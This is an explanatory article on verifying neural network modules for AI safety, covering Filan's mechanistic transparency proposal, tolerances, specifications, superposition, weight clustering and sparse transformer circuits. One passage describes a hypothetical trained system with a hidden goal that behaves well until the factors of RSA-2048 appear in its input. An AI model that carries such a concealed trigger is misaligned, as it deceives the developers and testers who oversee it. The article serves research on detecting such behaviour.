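# Verifiable descriptions of neural network modules as a route to AI safety

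## The proposal and the ideas it rests on

Verifying neural network modules is a proposed method for deciding whether an artificial intelligence system is safe to use. After training a neural network, and before letting the system act in the world, developers would divide the network into parts, write down what each part computes, prove that these descriptions match the network, and use them to judge whether the whole system is safe. The proposal belongs to mechanistic interpretability, a field that the review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) describes as reverse engineering what a network has learned into algorithms and concepts that people can understand. Daniel Filan, a researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley, gave an early statement of much of the proposal in an online post, which CHAI's *Daniel Filan Posts on Mechanistic Transparency for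 Machine Learning* (2018) announced on 10 June 2018. He extended it in 2020.

### What a trained network is

A neural network is a long calculation built from many small units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a simple function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The result is the neuron's activation. Neurons are arranged in layers, and the activations of one layer are the inputs to the next. The weights stay fixed after training, while the activations depend on the input.

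Two neurons are enough to compute the distance between two inputs, a and b. The first neuron computes ReLU(a − b), the second computes ReLU(b − a), and the output is their sum. Whichever input is larger, one neuron gives the gap between them and the other gives zero, so the output is |a − b|.

In practice, an automatic process called training sets the weights. It starts from random values, then repeatedly runs the network on examples, measures the error as a single number called the loss, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The result is a very large table of numbers with no explanation of what they do. In his doctoral thesis, *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks*, Filan (2024) trained small networks to read handwritten digits. Each had four layers of 256 neurons between input and output, and about 400,000 weights. Modern networks can have trillions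 of weights, and a single neuron can connect to more than 10,000 others.

Language models use a design called the transformer. The model first cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each position in the text a list of numbers that successive layers update. Each layer contains attention heads and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron). An attention head moves information between positions. At each position, it computes a weight for every earlier position and adds in a transformed copy of the numbers held there, scaled by that weight. The MLP works on each position separately and consists of neurons like those described above. Some heads have a recognisable function. Induction heads, for example, find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict whatever followed it. If a text has mentioned "Mrs Alvarez", these heads make "Alvarez" more likely after the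 next "Mrs".

### Why passing tests is weak evidence

Developers mostly judge a network by running it on examples held back from training. A good score shows that the network does well on similar inputs. But the weights also determine its output on every other input, and two networks can give the same outputs on an entire test set but different outputs on almost all other inputs.

Filan gives an example from CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player steers a figure towards a coin. The reward is zero until the figure gets close to the coin, when it becomes 10 and the game ends. He trained networks to predict the reward from pictures of the game, and their loss on held-back pictures was low. Then he edited some pictures by hand. One of the networks, which had received extra training on inputs built to provoke mistakes, predicted an average reward of 8.9 for the unedited pictures. The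 average fell to 4.6 when he moved both the figure and the coin to the left, and to 0.03 when he placed the coin above the figure, so that the figure jumps up to reach it. A different network predicted a reward of 724 for an image that Filan had optimised to score highly, although the true reward never exceeds 10.

He concluded that the networks had not learned to represent the distance to the coin and use it properly, although anyone who saw only their low test loss would have guessed that they had. These were small networks on a toy task, so the result doesn't show how often large models fail in this way.

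### Modules, descriptions and proofs

In a 2023 interview with Filan on the podcast AXRP, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda compared his work to recovering a program's source code from its binary. Programmers write source code, with names and visible structure, and a compiler turns it into a binary, a file of machine instructions that runs but is very hard to read. The comparison is limited because a trained network never had source code, so there may be no tidy original to recover.

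Large programs are manageable because programmers build them out of modules. A module is a part that one can treat as a single unit with inputs and outputs. In a neural network, it might be a group of neurons, an attention head or a set of weights. In a program, it might be a routine that finds the midpoint between two positions in a list by adding them and halving the sum. A description of this module states what it computes, such as "returns the midpoint, rounded down". A specification is a precise condition that the module must satisfy, such as that the result always lies between the two positions. On a machine whose largest whole number is 2,147,483,647, the routine will pass every test on lists of ordinary length but fail when the two positions add up to more than that limit, because the sum wraps round to a negative number.

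In formal verification, a program called a verifier tries to prove that a specification holds for every input in a stated set, called the domain. If the domain is all positions up to one billion, the proof is easy because two such numbers add up to at most two billion, which is under the limit. If the domain is every position that the machine can store, no proof exists, and the verifier may find a pair of positions that breaks the condition. Formal verification is attractive because a finite proof covers even inputs that nobody has run.

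The same reasoning applies to weights. Suppose that both inputs lie between 0 and 1, and that training has produced the two-neuron distance calculation with one weight slightly off, so that the first neuron computes ReLU(a − 0.98b). Whether "computes the distance between a and b" is still a correct description depends on the tolerance, which is the largest difference allowed between a module's output and the output its description specifies.

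- If a is at least as large as b, the second neuron gives zero and the first gives (a − b) + 0.02b. The error is 0.02b, which cannot exceed 0.02.
- If a is smaller than b, the second neuron gives the exact distance, and the first adds less than 0.02b on top.

These cases cover every input in the domain, so the description is faithful (it matches what the module computes) to within a tolerance of 0.02. With a tolerance of 0.01 it is false, for example at a = b = 1. If the inputs can grow without limit, it is false for any fixed tolerance.

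### Filan's proposal

In 2018, Filan asked for a tool that takes a trained network and returns something like pseudocode, a program written for human readers, which developers could understand without running the system. He called this mechanistic transparency. The pseudocode could use large operations such as "sort" or "detect cats", as long as each was broken down into further pseudocode, and so on until a person could work out the behaviour of each piece with pen and paper within an hour.

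The pseudocode had to be faithful, meaning that replacing each operation with its own pseudocode, at every level, should produce the original network or one so close to it that the differences do not matter. If the match was only close, Filan thought developers should deploy the reconstruction, since that was the network they had explained.

Faithful descriptions are easy to write, though, and can be uninformative. If f1 is the first 128 layers of a 256-layer image classifier and f2 is the rest, the description "output = f2(f1(input))" is exactly right but explains nothing about how the network classifies images. So Filan also required that the pieces make sense to a person, such as edge detectors that feed into detectors for floppy ears and textures, which in turn are used to classify the picture. He wanted the pieces to match the natural divisions in the computation. A convolutional network,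 for example, applies the same small pattern detector all over an image, and a good tool should recover that repetition even from a version of the network that lists every connection separately.

He expected strategy to be easier to read than perception. It is hard to explain how to recognise a laptop, but much easier to explain how to play Tetris once a lower-level module has located the pieces. Developers with such pseudocode could compare a system with a theory of how a safe one should work, or search the system for a subroutine that deceives people.

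In 2020 Filan explained that most approaches to AI alignment he knew of were constructive, meaning that they started from some blueprint for a safe system. He had no blueprint and took an analytic approach instead. He wanted to use the tool to understand systems that other people built, so that dangerous ones could be kept out of use. This assumes that if developers could easily check whether a system would be disastrous, they would run the check and hold the system back if it failed. Filan mainly wanted developers to be able to determine whether their system has the cognitive ability to cause human extinction, and whether it might try. Deliberate misuse by research groups and bad interactions between separately released systems were not his main concern.

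The question had to be answered before deployment, and he did not think simulation could answer it. No simulator covers every situation the chief executive of Amazon might face. Some situations also depend on the system's own actions, which change its surroundings, and other people will study its behaviour and try to exploit it.

His example of RSA-2048 is an extreme case. This 617-digit number is the product of two large primes, which nobody had found when Filan wrote. Suppose that training produces a system with a goal of its own, which behaves well until the two primes appear in its input. The system could recognise them with one multiplication, but no tester could have included them in a test because nobody was able to find them. Yet they might well turn up after deployment. A complete and faithful description of the network would include the check for them, even though nobody could trigger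 it. It is less clear whether anyone could extract that description. Filan allowed that some of the necessary information might be impossible to extract in polynomial time, meaning a running time that grows at a manageable rate with the size of the network.

He also required that the methods for extracting and interpreting the description rest on trusted algorithms. A machine learning system could take part only after developers had made it transparent and verified it, perhaps in stages, with each checked system helping to check the next. Otherwise, a hidden fault in the checker could let a faulty network pass. The thesis is less strict on this point. In it, Filan mentions language models as a possible way to interpret groups of neurons, but notes that nobody had yet shown the approach to be effective.

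Much depends on how readable networks are to begin with, and here Filan hoped that developers could train for transparency at little or no cost in performance. The usual means is a regulariser, a penalty that developers add to the loss:

total loss = task loss + λ × penalty

The penalty is a measurable stand-in for how hard the network is to understand, and λ sets how much it counts. Filan pointed to findings that networks can perform well under tight constraints on their weights, and that many different networks do about equally well on the same task. Some of those networks may be readable, but the findings don't imply that any are. He also cited a method that trains networks so that small decision trees can represent them. On recognising certain speech sounds, the tree scored about 0.75 and an ordinary network about 0.95, where guessing scores 0.5. Filan agreed that the method did not work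 very well, but defended it as a first attempt.

Later work is more encouraging, at least for simple behaviours. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* describes networks in which each neuron has only a few dozen connections, instead of the thousands a neuron has in an ordinary network. The researchers found small circuits (subsets of a network's components and connections) that people could understand and that were sufficient to produce the behaviour being studied.

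Readable pseudocode is of little use to someone who does not know what to look for. Filan therefore paired transparency with agent foundations, by which he meant a theory of what agents look like and which facts about their structure could make them misbehave. He insisted on structural definitions, which developers can apply by examining a system before it runs. Defining an agent as a system whose behaviour is easiest to predict by assuming that it pursues an objective would not meet this requirement, because the definition depends on who is predicting and on watching the system act. Filan used temperature as an example of a concept that can be defined in both ways. It can be defined through the relation between a system's energy and its entropy, which on his account involves an observer's beliefs, or as the reading on a thermometer, and the two definitions agree for almost all systems. He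 conceded that there was not yet a comparable way to measure "belief" or "optimisation". Critics also objected that understanding a network might take far more resources than training it.

### The chain of steps

Filan later described the idea in terms of programs. On this view, a deep network may carry out a program of many steps, and anyone who wants to read the program needs to find its subroutines. That seems to require modularity, with parts that are separate enough to study one at a time and that each specialise in something. Filan left open what kind of check would show that a description is faithful. Formal verification is the strictest candidate, and if it is used, the proposal becomes a chain of five steps.

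1. Divide the trained network into modules.
2. Describe what each module computes, in words, a formula or a program.
3. Check each description against the network over a stated domain and tolerance, by experiment where nothing better is available and by proof where a verifier can manage it.
4. Combine the checked descriptions into a claim about the whole network, keeping account of the errors that build up from one module to the next and of whatever the descriptions leave out.
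5. Conclude from that claim whether the system is safe to deploy. Filan imagined three possible verdicts, "OK", "dangerous" and "don't know", and thought the question was how often the tools would have to return "don't know".

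## What verification would have to establish

"This module is verified" can mean at least four different things:

1. The description matches the module.
2. The description satisfies the specification.
3. The described modules account for the whole network.
4. Meeting the specification prevents the harm that people are worried about.

Filan's proposal needs all four, and each can hold while the next one fails. To illustrate the differences, suppose a self-driving car has two obstacle detectors, which output numbers a and b between 0 (the road is clear) and 1 (an obstacle is certain). A module in the car's neural network combines the two readings, and the car brakes when the result is above 0.5. The developers want the module to pass on the higher reading, so that neither detector's warning gets lost.

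A network can do this exactly. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, gives a small ReLU network that computes max(a, b), the larger of two numbers, as ReLU(a − b) + b. If a is larger, the first term adds the gap between them to b, and otherwise it adds nothing. Training is unlikely to find such tidy weights, so suppose that it produces this instead:

m(a, b) = 1.02·ReLU(a − b) + 0.99·b

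A researcher describes the module as d(a, b) = max(a, b). The specification is that the output must never fall more than 0.05 below either reading.

### Matching the description to the module

The claim that the description d matches the module m also involves an input x (here the pair of readings), a domain D and a tolerance ε.

For every x in D, |m(x) − d(x)| ≤ ε

*On Neural Network Equivalence Checking using SMT Solvers* (Eleftheriadis, Kekatos and colleagues, 2022) defines approximate equivalence between two networks with almost the same condition. For a module with several outputs, the difference is a distance between two lists of numbers, such as the largest gap between corresponding numbers.

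In the example, there are two cases to check when both readings lie between 0 and 1.

- If a is at least as large as b, the module gives 1.02a − 0.03b where the description gives a. The difference is 0.02a − 0.03b, which runs from −0.01 (at a = b = 1) to 0.02 (at a = 1, b = 0).
- If a is smaller than b, the module gives 0.99b where the description gives b. The difference is −0.01b, which is never larger than 0.01 in size.

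The largest error is therefore 0.02. The description is faithful with a tolerance of 0.02 and false with a tolerance of 0.019.

The domain matters just as much. If the readings can go up to 10, the largest error is 0.2, at a = 10 and b = 0. If they range from −1 to 1, it is 0.05, at a = 1 and b = −1. The weights are the same in every case, so "accurate to within 0.02" means little without a stated domain.

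Choosing the domain is hard for a module in the middle of a network, because its inputs are whatever the earlier layers produce. If the domain leaves some of these out, the guarantee doesn't cover them, but if it includes many inputs that never occur, the tolerance may have to be much larger than the real inputs require. Whole networks have a similar problem. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) points out that there is usually no precise mathematical definition of the inputs a network will meet in use. The most common substitute is a set of small regions around the training examples.

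How small the tolerance should be depends on how the output is used. With a = 0.495 and b = 0, the maximum is 0.495 and the car should not brake, but the module gives 0.5049, an error of less than 0.01, and the car brakes. For classifiers, Eleftheriadis and colleagues also define a kind of equivalence that depends only on how a network ranks the classes. The outputs (0.3, 0.5, 0.2) and (0.25, 0.6, 0.15) count as equivalent because both rank the second class first, the first class second and the third class last.

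Tolerances also add up when a researcher simplifies a description in stages, as Filan's nested pseudocode would require. If the module is within 0.02 of one description, and that description is within 0.02 of a simpler one, the module is only guaranteed to be within 0.04 of the simpler one.

A generous tolerance can make a messy network look simple. Bollig gives a second network with the same structure but weights such as 0.33 and 1.13, and remarks that it is less clear what this one computes. For the inputs (3, 2), (4, 9) and (4, 93), it gives 3.049, 9.026 and 92.79, all close to the larger input. Working through the cases shows that, for inputs between 0 and 1, the output never differs from max(a, b) by more than 0.15. So "computes the maximum" is a faithful description of this network too on that range, if an error of 0.15 is acceptable.

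Finally, m has to be the module that will run. Cordeiro and colleagues warn that verifiers usually work on a translated copy of the network, and that researchers have found discrepancies between versions using exact real numbers and versions using a computer's rounded numbers.

### How strong the guarantee is

The formula above is a worst-case guarantee, which is one of four kinds that people might offer. From strongest to weakest, they are:

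1. Exact equality, where the tolerance is zero. Bollig's first network equals max(a, b) for all real numbers.
2. A worst-case guarantee, where the error never exceeds a stated tolerance anywhere in the domain.
3. A proved average, where the error is small on average over a stated probability distribution. If every pair of readings between 0 and 1 is equally likely, the average error in the example is about 0.006.
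4. An estimate from samples, where someone runs the module on some inputs and reports the errors.

A worst-case guarantee limits the average error under any distribution of inputs, but not the reverse. The average error is 0.006, but the error is 0.02 in one corner of the domain, and a car whose second detector has failed might spend a lot of time there.

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, proved results about the average accuracy of small transformers that output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Running the models on all of the roughly 16.8 million possible sequences gave an average accuracy of 99.92%. A much shorter proof, which used some knowledge of how the models work, guaranteed at least about 95.3%. Neither figure shows which sequences fail. Even at 99.92%, a model gets about 13,000 sequences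 wrong, and its accuracy would be the same if those were the ones that mattered most.

Sampling is weaker still, because it can miss the bad inputs altogether. A claim that the example module is accurate to within 0.019 would be false, but only about one in 1,200 random pairs of readings would show the error. A test on 100 random pairs would miss it about 92% of the time.

The gap can be large in real networks. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) searched small image-processing networks for circuits that match the full network to within a set tolerance. One version of the search checked the match on sampled inputs, and the other used a verifier to prove it for every input in a small region around given examples. Depending on the dataset, only 9.5% to 46.5% of the circuits that passed on samples stayed within the tolerance throughout the region. All the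 proved circuits did, and they were only slightly larger. But the searches with proofs took between 3 and 50 minutes on average, while sampling took less than a second.

There is also a theoretical reason to expect verification to take a lot of computation. *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* (2021) shows that proving two ReLU networks equivalent to within a tolerance is coNP-complete. For every known algorithm for problems of this kind, the running time can grow faster than any polynomial in the size of the networks.

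Even a proof that the average error is low may not be enough for Filan's purposes. In his RSA-2048 example, the trigger is so unlikely that the system's average error would be close to zero under any ordinary distribution.

### From the description to the specification

A faithful description can still fail the specification. Suppose the developers had been more worried about false alarms and had required the output to stay below 0.5 unless both detectors report more than 0.5. The description max(a, b) violates this requirement at a = 1 and b = 0, where its output is 1. If the description is faithful, the module violates the requirement too, which is useful for the developers to learn.

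The actual specification, that the output never falls more than 0.05 below either reading, does follow for readings between 0 and 1:

- The maximum is never below either reading, so d(a, b) ≥ a and d(a, b) ≥ b.
- The module is never more than 0.02 below the maximum, so m(a, b) ≥ d(a, b) − 0.02.
- The output is therefore at least a − 0.02 and at least b − 0.02, which leaves 0.03 to spare.

This argument uses the weights only to establish the tolerance. Verifying through descriptions is attractive because reasoning about a maximum is much easier than reasoning about a table of numbers. However, reasoning from the description and tolerance alone loses information, and this becomes clear on larger domains.

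| Range of both readings | Largest error | Furthest the output falls below a reading | Is the specification met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0.02 | 0.01 | Yes, and it follows from the description |
| 0 to 5 | 0.1 | 0.05 | Yes, but it does not follow from the description |
| 0 to 10 | 0.2 | 0.1 | No |

In the middle row, the module meets the specification, but the description and its tolerance are too coarse to prove it. The largest errors all make the output too high, which is harmless here, but the tolerance allows errors of the same size in either direction.

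The same thing happened with ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft that issues turn advisories. Researchers have proposed neural networks as a compact replacement for its large lookup table. Each network takes five measurements, such as the distance and angle to another aircraft, and chooses between "clear of conflict" and four kinds of turn. *Approximate Bisimulation Relations for Neural Networks* (2022) reports an attempt to check a property of 27 of these networks, each with 300 hidden neurons, by checking replacements with 20. There was a guaranteed limit on how far the outputs of each original and its replacement could differ. The checks showed that 18 of the originals had the property. The other nine replacements failed, which did not show whether their originals were safe or unsafe, so someone would have to verify those originals directly. The small networks were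 not readable descriptions, but the reasoning was the same as in the car example.

### Which properties can be specified

Seshia, Desai and colleagues (2018), in *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks*, survey the properties that researchers have managed to write down for neural networks. They include:

- Input-output limits: if the inputs satisfy one condition, the outputs must satisfy another. The 0.05 rule is an example. Another comes from the engineers who designed the ACAS Xu software: if the other aircraft is directly ahead and approaching, the network must not advise "clear of conflict".
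- Robustness: a small change to the input must not change the output much. In symbols, if ‖x − x′‖ ≤ r then ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ s, where r and s are small numbers and the bars measure distance. The condition is local if x is one particular input, and global if it can be any input.
- Monotonicity: raising a certain input must never lower the output. A bank might require that an applicant with a higher income, and otherwise identical details, never does worse.
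- Invariance: certain changes must make no difference, such as moving a car to another part of the picture when the network's task is to report whether there is a car.
- Fairness: for example, two loan applicants who differ only in gender must get the same decision. Other definitions compare the probabilities of a decision across whole groups.

The step from description to module can also go wrong for any property that compares two outputs, such as monotonicity. The description is monotonic, because the maximum of two numbers never falls when one of them rises. But the module is not monotonic, since with a = 1, raising b from 0 to 0.5 lowers its output from 1.02 to 1.005. The description, which is accurate to within 0.02, guarantees only that raising a reading never lowers the module's output by more than 0.04, because the output could be 0.02 too high before the change and 0.02 too low after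 it.

These comparisons are also awkward for existing tools. Cordeiro and colleagues explain that VNN-LIB, the standard language for giving specifications to verifiers, describes the inputs and outputs of one network at a time. It cannot express a condition on hidden neurons, where most modules are. A researcher can work around this limit by treating the module as a separate network. Hadad and colleagues similarly joined each circuit to a copy of the full network, which turned the comparison into a condition on the outputs of a single larger network.

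Every property on the list limits a measurable quantity or relates one output to another, so nobody has to define the correct answer for every input. But a specification for "recognises a pedestrian" would need a formula for exactly which grids of pixels show a pedestrian. Seshia and colleagues think it is very hard, if not impossible, to write a formal specification for tasks that imitate human perception. Bollig similarly argues that anyone who could write down the rule for telling dogs from cats would probably not need a neural network.

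Robustness is a common substitute, but a poor one on its own, because a network that answers "no pedestrian" to every picture is perfectly robust. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) suggests using a second trained network in place of the missing formula. One could then require the driving network to slow down whenever the second network finds a pedestrian. This gives the verifier something precise to check, but any mistake the second network makes becomes a mistake in the specification being proved. *AutoSpec* (2024) generates specifications automatically so that people don't have to write them by hand, but someone still has to judge whether a generated specification is the right one.

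### The rest of the network

Suppose the module meets its specification, but the car's network also contains a connection that nobody has described, which bypasses the module and subtracts 0.6 from the braking signal whenever the windscreen wipers are on. When both detectors output 1 and the wipers are on, the module correctly outputs 0.99, but the braking signal is 0.39. The car doesn't brake, even though everything proved about the module is still true.

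So the developers also need to know that the described modules account for the network's behaviour, or at least how much the unexplained part can affect it. If the unexplained part can never shift the braking signal by more than 0.02, the signal stays within 0.04 of the higher reading and the 0.05 rule still holds. If its effect has no known limit, the proof about the module implies nothing about when the car will brake. Showing that nothing else in the network interferes is much harder than showing that a module does one job well.

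### From the specification to the harm

*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) defines verified AI as AI with strong, ideally provable, assurances of correctness relative to mathematically specified requirements. Such an assurance is only as good as the requirements. For example, if both detectors miss a pedestrian in dark clothing, they report a = b = 0, the module outputs zero, and the car keeps driving. Yet the module has met its specification, and the developers may have described every other part of the network correctly too.

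In ACAS Xu, the rule about an approaching aircraft concerns a single decision by the network, but whether two aircraft collide depends on a long series of decisions, each of which changes the positions from which the next one starts. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, note that most verification work on these networks had dealt with decisions in isolation and left out collision avoidance, the system's main purpose. When they analysed an approximation of the whole control loop, they found it unsafe, even though they assumed perfect sensors, instant compliance with every advisory, ideal manoeuvres and an intruder that only flies straight.

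For cars and aircraft, engineers can at least specify the outcome directly. Seshia and colleagues give the example of an emergency braking system, which must always keep a moving car at least a fixed distance from any obstacle. This condition concerns positions on the road, so it doesn't require a definition of what a pedestrian looks like. But it doesn't determine what each module must do. In earlier work, some of the same researchers used such conditions to work out where to look for dangerous mistakes by the obstacle detector, and they stress that this did not give them a specification for the detector itself.

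It is much harder to see what would play the part of distance in Filan's question about human extinction.

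## Dividing a trained network into modules

The module in the car example had two inputs, one output and a function that can be described in one sentence. A trained network has no labelled parts like this, so someone has to choose where one module ends and the next begins. A bad choice makes the descriptions very long, or makes the modules so dependent on each other that nobody can check one without checking the others.

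### Why layers and neurons make poor modules

The obvious divisions in a network's design, such as layers, don't make good modules. Layers are too large. Each one contributes to almost everything the network can do, so a description of a single layer would have to cover all of those abilities.

Neurons are small enough, but a single neuron is often polysemantic, meaning that it has several unrelated functions. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names, depending on the context. According to *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), neurons in the first MLP layer of language models are often extremely polysemantic, and in the image classifier InceptionV1 polysemantic neurons become more common in later layers.

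The 2022 paper offers an explanation called superposition, which means that a network stores more features than it has dimensions to store them in. A feature is a property of the input that the network keeps track of, such as "this is a date". Suppose that a layer has only two numbers in which to store three features. It can give each feature its own direction in the plane, with 120 degrees between them:

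- Feature A: (1, 0)
- Feature B: (−0.5, 0.87)
- Feature C: (−0.5, −0.87)

A later neuron can detect a feature by using that feature's pair as its weights. If only A is present, the layer holds (1, 0). The weighted sums are 1 for A and −0.5 for B and C, and ReLU turns the negative sums into zero, so all three readings are right. If A and B are both present, the layer holds (0.5, 0.87), and the readings for A and B are only 0.5 each. If all three are present, the pairs cancel out and every reading is zero.

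Superposition therefore works well when features are rare, because they seldom occur together, but it is less suitable for anyone who wants a worst-case guarantee. The description "This neuron detects A" is exactly right if every input in the domain has at most one feature. Its error can reach 0.5 if two features may occur together, and 1 if all three may. The layer's own two numbers are even harder to describe, since the first is 1 for A, −0.5 for B and −0.5 for C.

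*Toy Models of Superposition* presents superposition as likely in real networks, and the neat geometric patterns as much less certain. Polysemantic neurons can also have other causes, and *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) treats superposition and polysemanticity as related but distinct. *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024) reports that random starting weights can produce polysemantic neurons even in a network with more neurons than features. Making a network wider would therefore not reliably limit each neuron to a single feature.

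### Clustering the weights

If single neurons are too small and layers are too big, the right modules might be groups of neurons. Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, looked for such groups using only the weights. They treated the network as a graph in which each neuron is a point and each connection has the size of its weight, ignoring the sign. A network is clusterable if its neurons fall into groups with strong connections inside each group and weak connections between groups. The measure is the normalised cut, or n-cut:

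n-cut = W(X₁)/V(X₁) + W(X₂)/V(X₂) + … + W(Xₖ)/V(Xₖ)

X₁ to Xₖ are the groups. W(X) is the total weight of the connections that leave group X, and V(X) is the total weight of the connections to or from its neurons, counting those inside the group twice. If the connections inside a group add up to 3 and those leaving it add up to 2, the group contributes 2/(3 + 3 + 2) = 0.25 to the n-cut. The n-cut divided by the number of groups is the average share of a group's connection weight that leaves the group.

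Finding the division with the lowest n-cut is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently for every large network. The researchers approximated it with spectral clustering, which uses the eigenvectors of a matrix built from the graph to give each neuron a position. Strongly connected neurons tend to end up close together, and the method then groups nearby neurons. They set the number of groups to 12.

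A low n-cut can arise by chance, because a few large weights will make some groups look tight wherever those weights fall. The researchers therefore shuffled the weights within each layer and clustered the shuffled network in the same way, repeating this 50 times for each network, or 100 for the largest. The table gives some of their results, and its last column shows the n-cut divided by 12.

| Network | N-cut after training | Average n-cut when shuffled | Share of weight leaving a group |
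|---|---|---|---|
| Digit classifier, ordinary training | 10.02 | 10.17 | 84% |
| Digit classifier, dropout and pruning | 8.35 | 9.25 | 70% |
| Digit classifier, L1 penalty and pruning | 10.06 | 2.72 | 84% |
| Small convolutional network for digits, pruning | 10.46 | 10.03 | 87% |
| VGG network for small photographs, dropout and pruning | 6.34 | 7.98 | 53% |
| Inception-V3, trained on the ImageNet photographs | 2.91 | 2.94 | 24% |

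The digit classifiers are the same size as those in Filan's thesis. Dropout switches off random neurons during training, pruning sets 90% of the weights to zero, and an L1 penalty adds the sizes of the weights to the loss. All five digit classifiers trained with dropout and pruning were more clusterable than all of their shuffled copies. This structure seems to come from learning. When Filan and colleagues trained similar networks on random images they could not learn to classify, the networks were no more clusterable than their shuffled copies. When the set of random images was small enough to memorise, all ten networks trained without dropout were more clusterable than all of their shuffled copies.

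But the groups are far from separate. In the pruned digit classifiers, an average of 70% of a group's connection weight still goes to other groups, compared with 77% after shuffling. The figure is much lower for Inception-V3, but also for its shuffled copies, which the researchers attribute to the network's modular design. Training with the L1 penalty made the digit classifiers far less clusterable than their shuffled copies, and after pruning, none of the small convolutional networks was more clusterable than all of its shuffled copies.

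Developers can encourage a network to form clusters. In one experiment, researchers randomly gave each hidden neuron one of ten tags before training, multiplied the weights between differently tagged neurons by 0.6, and strengthened those between neurons with the same tag. After pruning, the share of weight leaving a group was 48%, and test accuracy was still about 98%. The same method had little effect on convolutional networks.

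Even tight clusters need not have separate functions. In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) compared clustered groups of neurons with random groups of the same size in the same layer. They measured how much the network's performance fell when they switched off each group, and how consistently the neurons in each group responded to the same features. Clustered groups were unusually likely to be important, though not always more important on average. Their neurons responded more consistently to shared input features, but not to the classes the network was supposed to recognise.

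Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, started with a network already divided in two and tested whether the halves developed different functions. Each half was a sub-network of 100 neurons that received its own handwritten digit. The combined network had to output the first digit if both were odd or both were even, and the second digit otherwise. Each half therefore needed to send the other only whether its digit was odd or even, although up to 10,000 connections were possible in each direction.

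On two of their three measures, the halves began to specialise in their own digits only when fewer than about 1% of the possible connections were present. The third measure rose only slightly until that share fell below about 11%. A standard score for structural modularity, which cannot exceed 0.5 for two equal groups, could be as high as 0.35 with little or no specialisation. By that standard, if half of a network's connection weight crosses every boundary between its parts, those parts are very unlikely to work independently.

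Clustering also provides little of the information needed to verify a group of neurons. The n-cut measures the size of weights, but one group's effect on another also depends on activations. A small weight can carry a large signal if the activation it multiplies is large. To prove something about a group on its own, a researcher would need to know the range of values that could arrive along every incoming connection. Clustering assigns almost every neuron to a group, but it doesn't describe what any group does, so the whole network remains unexplained.

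### Training networks that are easier to divide

Ordinary training does little to separate a network's functions. Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, point out that swapping neurons within a layer changes neither the loss nor the usual penalties. Their method, Brain-Inspired Modular Training, gives every neuron a position in space and penalises long connections. It also uses an L1 penalty and swaps neurons, as *Evaluating Brain-Inspired Modular Training in Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) explains. On simple tasks, such as computing a formula, the resulting networks had modules that were visible in a diagram. Liu and colleagues don't show that this works for language models.

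In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tested the same idea on a larger scale. They trained transformers on Python code. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero, gradually lowering the number they kept. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. A neuron with so few connections can't easily distribute its computation across many others.

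The researchers then chose 20 simple tasks in which the model must pick one of two ways to continue a program, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still did well when they froze every other neuron and channel (a single number that the model stores or passes along) at its average value. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models (ordinary models, with nearly all weights nonzero) that predicted code equally well. When the researchers instead froze the circuit and left the rest of the model running, the model did much worse, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient for these tasks.

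The circuit for quotation marks has only nine connections. One neuron detects that a quotation mark has occurred, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second to the end of the string, where that value determines which mark comes next.

A circuit for closing lists in Python shows why an exact account is useful. The model must write "]]" at the end of a nested list and "]" at the end of a flat one. It does this by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the tokens so far and checking whether the average is high enough. Two open brackets give an average of 0.2 over ten tokens but only 0.02 over 100, so the researchers predicted that a long enough nested list would make the model write a single bracket. It did, even with the whole model running. An unmatched bracket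 in a comment caused the opposite mistake, making the model write "]]" after a flat list. The attack with long lists also worked on dense models of similar ability.

The unexplained part is easy to count here, at least in connections. The four components of the quotation mark circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses nine of them. The six channels in the account of the bracket circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the model, and the components left out of the account have another 1,217. The quotation mark circuit's interface is short enough to list in full, which is a good start for a verifier, but the bracket circuit's would be much harder to handle.

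The experiments also don't show that the remaining connections are harmless. A circuit that works while the rest of the network is frozen at its average values might fail when another part of the network takes an unusual value. These circuits have only passed tests on examples, whereas Hadad and colleagues checked theirs with a verifier. Gao and colleagues say that full confidence would require a stricter kind of test. Circuits can also share parts. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that many single weights in sparse models, unlike those in dense models, can be explained individually, but that one weight can take part in several circuits and do something different in each.

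The main drawback of sparse models is that they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of the same ability. Gao and colleagues found it hard to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights without losing interpretability, and think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. These drawbacks are much larger than Filan had hoped.

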